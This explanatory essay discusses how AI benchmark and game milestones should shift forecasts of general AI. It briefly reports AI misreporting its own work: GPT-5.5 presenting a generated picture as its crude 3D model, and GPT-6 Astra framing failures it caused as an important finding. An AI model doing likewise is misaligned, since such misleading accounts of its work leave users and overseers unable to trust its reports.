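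Forecasters make a similar mistake when they treat related milestones as independent evidence. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, then an updated version went unbeaten in 60 games, and then it beat Ke Jie. A forecaster who gave each event a likelihood ratio of 2 and multiplied them would go from 20% to 67%. But after the win over Lee, the other two were likely whether or not the forecast was correct. If each of those two gets a ratio of 1.1, the odds are 0.25 × 2 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 0.605, a probability of 38%.

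The last row matters because a failure should also move the forecast. Before the match, this forecaster puts the probability of a win at 48% (80% of 20%, plus 40% of 80%). A win would move the forecast to 33% and a failure would move it to 8%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two forecasts average to the 20% the forecaster started with. So anyone who wouldn't change their forecast after a win can't treat a failure as evidence that general AI is far away.

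A low score and a high score on the same test don't have to move a forecast by the same amount. ARC Prize treats a low score on its games as strong evidence against general AI and a high score as much weaker evidence for it. This is consistent only if models were likely to master the games fairly soon whether or not general AI was close, which is not the impression ARC Prize gave in its March publicity.

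### When a larger update is reasonable

For most of the famous wins, engineers did much of the adapting by choosing the game, building the inputs and training a new system for it. This can succeed even if general AI is a century away. A single model handling many tasks that nobody had prepared it for would be harder to explain if general AI were that far off, because the model has to do the adapting itself. The fifth row therefore has a ratio of 3.

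Robotics provides a recent example from outside games. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Fable 5.2 controls physical robots much better than its predecessors, including on tasks it was not explicitly trained for. On RoboDojo, a public test with a simulated two-armed robot, it did better than most AI systems built specifically to control robots. By contrast, DeepMind had needed a league of specialised agents to get one program to play StarCraft well.

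A system with no "explicit" training for a test may still have been prepared for it. A language model's training data contains a lot about robots, and a company can train on tasks that resemble a test without using the test itself. The same doubt applies to Astra and the private games of ARC-AGI-3. A forecaster can account for this doubt by assigning a higher chance of success to the world where general AI is far off. If that chance is 40% instead of 20%, the ratio drops from 3 to 1.5 and the new probability drops from 43% to 27%.

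### Do scores on different tests rise together?

A game score should also move a forecast more if it predicts scores on other tests well. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that among models of about the same age, scores on a game test and an office-work test follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5. A model two standard deviations above average at the game, ahead of about 98% of the other models, would on average be one standard deviation above average at office work, ahead of about 84%. With a correlation of 0.2, its expected office-work score would be ahead of only about 66%.

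Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which makes sense only if scores broadly rise together. But Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by subject and shows that the ranking changes. Astra led overall with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

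Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a similar profile. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked it first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design, but rated it poor at software engineering. Users can get a different impression. The newsletter Latent Space had early access to the first Astra, and its writers tried it on every practical task they could think of and decided that it was a fully capable AI engineer.

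The table compares two successive OpenAI models, Sol and Astra. The OSWorld figures are OpenAI's own, and the Terminal Bench figures come from MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Analysis*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Terminal Bench 4.0 (long tasks on a computer's command line) | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using ordinary computer programs) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
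| Epoch Capabilities Index | 162 | 166 |
| Artificial Analysis index | 61 | 61 |

None of these scores fell, but someone who had seen only the ARC-AGI-3 row would have expected much larger gains in the others. The comparison is a little unfair, because points on different scales aren't equivalent and the harness held Sol back more than Astra on the games. Even so, the jump on ARC-AGI-3 was a poor guide to how much the other scores improved.

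Any two tests will look more closely related than they are if the comparison covers several years, because new models beat old ones at nearly everything. A long rise on one test is therefore decent evidence that AI is getting better in general, but a sudden jump is much weaker evidence that everything else has jumped too.

### From games to paid work

Freelance work is a broader check on AI capability than any game. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real projects that clients had paid professionals to do, such as architectural plans, animations and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's summary page, also titled *Remote Labor Index*, the test contains 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional time. The score is the share of projects on which human judges rate the AI's work at least as good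 as the professional's.

In October 2025 the best agent completed six of 240 freelance projects, or 2.5%. Less than eight months later Claude Fable 5 completed 38, or 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3%, or about 99 projects, for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The model that had scored 99.9% on unfamiliar games completed about one in five of the freelance projects.

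Some of the early rise came from the harness, as it had on ARC-AGI-3. For the mid-2026 round, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticised the work until that agent accepted it or the budget ran out. Worker agents tend to overrate their own output, so the critic helped. This setup is closer to how people use the models, but it means the 2.5% and 15.8% figures don't measure the models alone.

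The Center also tried to replace its human judges with an AI judge. It tuned the judge on four earlier models until its scores matched the human ones, then used it on two newer models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. The judge still put the models in almost the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two measures can therefore rank models similarly and still differ by a factor of two or three on how much work a model can do.

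One reason was that the judge was bad at opening and inspecting the files. In a bathroom redesign project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator as if it showed the 3D model it had built, which was crude and misshapen.

People made the opposite mistake with the first low score. Scale AI, which helped create the index, concluded from the 2.5% that fear of imminent, widespread automation was "not supported by the data". United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* recommended citing the result to anyone who says that AI will replace all remote workers within five years. Neither was wrong about what agents could do in 2025, and the university added that AI was still improving. But a single low score doesn't show how fast scores will rise, and this one rose more than sixteenfold in just over a year.

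Epoch AI got a less flattering result when it tested models on its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results against what it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. It stresses that a score of 65% means a failed task, since a manager would have rejected or revised every output. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

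The November round included newer models, but none of the six met the employee standard on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

The average share of a task's requirements that a model meets can rise a long way before the model starts completing whole tasks. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 82%, it meets all ten about 14% of the time, and at 95%, about 60%. This calculation assumes the requirements are independent, which real ones aren't, but it shows why automation can seem to stall and then arrive quickly.

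Fable 5.2 matched professionals on 41.3% of freelance projects but met Epoch's standard on none of its tasks. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If the November round had about as many tasks as the October one, a model with a 41.3% chance on each would fail them all only about 0.3% of the time. Epoch's tasks demand more judgement and more knowledge of how the organisation works than the freelance projects do. Scores also stay low when a test drops tasks that models have mastered. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

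Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models had gone from struggling with the card game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. A run ends in a clear win or loss, and a model can learn from thousands of them, whereas a research plan takes more work to grade.

### The case against dismissing games

Mathematics and much of programming share the exact rules, clear results and unlimited practice of games, though people who dismissed game results usually argued that real life has none of these. Someone who concluded from AlphaGo that machines could overtake people wherever a computer can check the result would have expected this to happen early in these fields, while those who dismissed AlphaGo as only a game had no particular reason to expect it.

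By the autumn of 2026 this had become a serious mistake. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reported that a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a conjecture about quantum computing, open since 2008, by the third day of work. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reported that physicists appointed by OpenAI had affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.2 put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours, and helped the company's engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

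Few forecasters had expected such speed. In a tournament that began in 2022, superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported these figures after AI had reached that level. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's unreleased model solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, within a year.

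The updating rule can also score these views. If someone gave Olympiad gold a 30% chance after watching AlphaZero, the result was 13 times as likely on that person's view as on the superforecasters', who gave it 2.3% (30 / 2.3). That ratio is much higher than any suggested above for a single game.

This argument has a gap, though, because nobody seems to have asked the forecasters what they thought of game results, so their mistake can't be attributed to dismissing those results. Someone could also have predicted the mathematics by watching language models and ignoring games.

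Game milestones still support a fairly specific lesson, that AI improves fastest where it can check its own results. Epoch's work test fits this lesson well, because the models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that depended on judgement or on picking up a style from examples. A forecaster who took this lesson from games would have expected both the proofs and the cluttered charts, but would have learned little about when AI could do everything else.

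### Forecasts that differ by decades

Published forecasts of general AI still differ widely, partly because they predict different things. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg sees a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform.

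The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) had a much harder target. The AGI must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost at most five times as much as the human labour. The question resolves when more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists.

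The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, assuming it does, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. Both dates are earlier than they would be without that assumption. If the experts' medians described one person, that person would give a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and would reach 50% in about 2057 or 2058.

The definition can't explain the whole gap. Legg also forecasts "full AGI", which could do everything the human mind can, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. He expects it three to six years after minimal AGI, so between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028. Full AGI requires at least as wide a range of intellectual abilities as the panel's version, yet Legg's dates are about 15 to 20 years before the experts' median. The panel's conditions on cost and commercial use may explain some of the difference,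 but most of it is probably real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

The 2016 survey of researchers is a cleaner test of wording. Similar groups answered about either every task or every occupation, and their combined answers differed by about 77 years.

The experts' dates call for caution. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that forecasting AI takes different skills from doing AI research, and casts doubt on researchers' specific numbers. The panel also answered in April and May 2026, before Astra and the summer's advances in mathematics, and its short-term forecasts were already falling behind. The median expert predicted that, by the end of 2026, the longest software task an AI model would complete 80% of the time would be one that takes a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey had closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

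The AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI might develop, used this kind of measurement to forecast when there will be an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier. Coding times may be a good basis for that forecast but a poor one for the panel's, because on the Remote Labor Index the models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Transcribing music, for example, is quick for a professional but still beyond the models.

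The same milestone can be strong evidence for one forecast and weak evidence for another when their targets differ this much. Astra's 99.9% result is directly relevant to Legg's minimal AGI, since most people can learn a simple game by trying things. It is weaker evidence for the panel's definition, which limits the cost, because Astra's run cost roughly 26 times as much per game as ARC Prize's human testers.
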